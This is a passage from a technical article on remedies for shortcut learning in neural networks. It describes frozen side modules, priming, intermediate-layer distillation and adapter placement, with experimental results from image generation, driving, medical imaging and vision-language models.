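The researchers train only $A$, while $S$, which is already trained, stays frozen. They then remove $S$ so that the text prompt controls the pose again. They tried two kinds of module for $S$. A ControlNet receives a map of the pose and facial landmarks. A LoRA, a compact set of changes to the generator's weights, learns the general style of the training photographs beforehand.

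This method uses gradient starvation deliberately. The second module has already removed the error due to pose, so the adapter gets almost no signal for learning the pose. If $x$ in the linear example stands for the pose, we want the backbone to be bypassed, and deleting the side route leaves a network that hardly passes the pose on. A frozen module has an advantage over the side route in that example because it reduces the error from the first step, so the adapter has no early period in which to learn the pose.

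| | Ordinary adapter | Trained with LoRA | Trained with ControlNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in head pose, in degrees | 16.1 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| Similarity of expression | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of face to the photograph | 0.715 | 0.671 | 0.712 |

The first two rows compare each picture with the one the generator makes from the same prompt without an adapter. The ControlNet version followed the prompt much better and kept nearly all the facial likeness. With full-body photographs, it also reduced the average error in body position from 167 to 138 pixels.

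The LoRA version lost some of the likeness. The LoRA had learned from portraits like those the adapter trained on, so it may have absorbed some facial features along with the style. A second module removes the adapter's training signal for whatever the module captures, including features the adapter was meant to learn. For the same reason, this remedy would not help the driving network. Speed predicts the pedal partly because cars stop at red lights, so a frozen speed module would absorb error that the network needs to learn about the lights from the camera. The finished car also still needs its speed reading.

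Kabus, Hackenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding interpretable ℓ1-regression into neural networks for uncovering temporal structure*, also give unwanted information its own route, but they keep that route in the finished model. Their videos show brain cells lighting up against a background that hardly changes. They subtract the average frame $\bar{x}$ from each frame before it enters the encoder. A simple linear model predicts the next latent code $\hat{z}_t$ from earlier ones, and the decoder $D$ turns it into a picture:

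$$\hat{x}_t = \big(D(\hat{z}_t) + 1\big)\odot\bar{x},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A skip connection supplies $\bar{x}$ at the end, so the latent code only has to describe what changes.

Unlike the skips in a U-Net, this one carries the same picture at every moment, so it can't help predict any change. The subtraction also keeps the background out of the encoder's input, whereas Goyal and colleagues only remove the adapter's incentive to learn the pose. The formula limits the design in two ways. A cell that is dark in the average frame needs a very large multiplier when it lights up. Any background that differs between recordings is missing from the shared average and still has to pass through the encoder.

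### A better shortcut

In a method they call priming, Wen, Qian and colleagues (*Fighting Fire with Fire*, 2022) add a new route that is easier than the unwanted one and roughly correct. One example is a driving network that receives several recent camera frames. It can infer the car's recent motion from them and copy the last action, much as Codevilla's network relied on the speed. A small priming module therefore receives only the latest frame, which shows little about motion, and roughly estimates the right action. The main network receives this estimate and all the frames, and produces the final action. Each module has its own loss. For image classification, the priming module receives a crop around the main object, so it can't use the background.

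The estimate is injected late, at an intermediate layer of the main network, and already resembles the answer, so its path to the output is very short. The speed reading also has a short path. Priming makes use of such a path by controlling what the late input contains.

The theoretical argument is that a network early in training behaves much like a linear function of its inputs. Under the assumptions of Wen and colleagues' proposition, it prefers such simple functions outside the range of the training data as well, so adding an input in which a good answer is simple changes what the network learns. They tested this on two formulas, $f_1 = 1.5x^5 + 2x$ and $f_2 = 1.5x^4 + 2x$, which are close together for $x$ between 0 and 1 but far apart between 1 and 2. The training labels came from $f_1$, with a little noise, and covered only the first range. The table gives the network's typical error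 in the second range:

| Priming input | Error measured against $f_1$ | Error measured against $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (always 0) | 18.13 | 8.84 |
| $x^4$ | 9.06 | 0.26 |
| $x^5$ | 0.24 | 9.08 |

The network learned the right formula when given $x^5$ as the extra input, but it learned the wrong one almost as accurately when given $x^4$, even though every label came from $f_1$. Its error within the training range was about 0.1 in both cases, so ordinary testing would not have revealed a bad choice of input.

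Wen and colleagues report that priming also beat several established methods on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, simulated robot control and simulated driving. They acknowledge that the chosen part of the input may lack something important, such as a pedestrian who has just disappeared behind a parked car. The main network can still use earlier frames in such cases. But the priming estimate has already reduced the error on ordinary frames, so most of the training signal for anything the estimate misses has to come from the rare exceptions.

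For the car with a speed reading, an engineer could prime the network with an estimate made from the camera alone. AdaptiveAD's branch without motion data plays a similar role.

### Training signals inside the backbone

A loss attached to a middle layer gives the backbone a signal that doesn't depend on how much error remains at the output. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) gets this signal from a teacher network fine-tuned on a small set of medical images without the misleading cue. The main network, the student, trains on a much larger set that contains the cue. Both networks have small linear classifiers attached at several depths. For each image, an extra loss penalises the student when its classifiers disagree with the teacher's, both at the intermediate layers and at the output.

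Suppose that a visible chest drain predicts a collapsed lung in the training X-rays. The student network could reduce its ordinary loss by detecting the drain, but its middle layers would then differ from those of a teacher that had learned to use features of the lung. In experiments on chest X-rays, skin lesions and synthetic brain scans, matching the intermediate layers reduced reliance on the cue more than matching the output alone. Boland and colleagues report that the student often did about as well as a network trained on data without the cue. The teacher could also be smaller than the student and have a different architecture, which is useful because a large teacher would overfit a small dataset.

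If the images in the clean subset contain a cue that nobody has noticed, the teacher can learn it and pass it on to the student.

In *SLA*, Li and colleagues also supervise the middle of the network, using a frozen model of three-dimensional space as the teacher. They first froze an existing robot model and trained a small network to recover depth from its visual features. The resulting depth maps lacked meaningful structure, but those from a model trained to match the teacher's features had it. The teacher is needed only during training. In real-world tests, the complete system averaged 83.8% success, 24 percentage points more than π0.5. However, it also had more training data and used state dropout, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the teacher.

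An extra loss can also train the wrong features. Lu and colleagues compared GAP with a method that trains the camera module to predict upcoming frames. Frame prediction raised success on the assembly task from 74.6% to 90.4%, but lowered it from 78.6% to 71.2% on a task where the robot had to put a hammer in a drawer. Many of the features that help predict a frame may be useless for choosing an action.

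### Where extra capacity helps

Engineers can also add trainable weights to a finished model, and one recent experiment suggests that the position of these weights matters more than their number. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, studied models that learn a task from labelled pictures in the prompt. Several models got worse when given more examples. One small model sorted photographs into four categories with 94% accuracy when it had no examples and 38% when it had 64 correctly labelled ones. Even some models that didn't deteriorate failed to learn a new rule from the examples and took the easier route of relying on what they had learned in pretraining.

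Rostami then trained adapters of equal size in two places. The early one covered the connector, which converts image features into the language model's format, and the early and middle layers of the language model. The late one covered the layers just before the output. On an invented task whose rule appeared only in the prompt, the early adapter raised accuracy with 16 examples from 39% to 91%. The late adapter didn't fix the problem and sometimes pushed accuracy below chance. The early adapter also performed better than the late one in two other architectures.

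An early adapter trained once on a synthetic task also helped with tasks it had not been trained on. With 16 examples, accuracy rose from chance to 71% on everyday photographs and 60% on pictures of clothing. A late adapter of the same size failed this test too.

Rostami concludes that the fault lies where the model combines pictures with text, but the experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. Every layer after an early adapter can build on its changes, while a late adapter of the same size has few layers left to influence. The early position may therefore be the best place for a repair even if the fault is partly elsewhere.

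The best position also depends on the purpose. When Rostami trained models on one task after another, late layers gave higher accuracy and less forgetting. But changes at late layers, including last-layer retraining, can't supply information that the earlier layers never combined.

### What engineers have to know first

Each remedy assumes some knowledge about the shortcut or about the intended solution:

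| Remedy | Knowledge needed before training |
|---|---|
| Input dropout | Which input carries the cue, and how often the network can do without it |
| Gradient scaling | Which input to hold back, how strongly and for how long |
| Removable route | A module that captures the unwanted information and nothing else |
| Priming | Which part of the input is enough for a roughly correct answer |
| Intermediate distillation | A set of examples without the cue |
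| Extra capacity | The layers where the intended computation fails |

Automatic measurements only partly replace this knowledge. The method of Peng and colleagues detects which input the network is learning from faster and slows learning from it, even if that input is the camera rather than the speed reading.

The layer is especially hard to choose in advance. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments on image classifiers, the dataset and the architecture together explained 87% of the variation in where networks encoded the cue. The place where fine-tuned networks lost the intended features depended more on how often the cue appeared and on the optimiser, which together explained 62% of the variation. These measurements predicted whether some layer-by-layer remedies, such as freezing certain layers, would succeed. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore doubt that a general remedy of this kind exists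 and recommend designing one for each dataset and architecture.

Rostami's result held across three architectures, but it concerned a different failure in a different kind of model. Other methods use several layers instead of choosing one. Boland and colleagues supervise several depths at once, and *SLA* learns how much weight to give each layer, because the best layer may differ between robot datasets.

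Measuring which layers are right for a new problem is also difficult. Tsoy and Konstantinov's method needs a clean version of the training set, and an engineer who had one could train on it instead.
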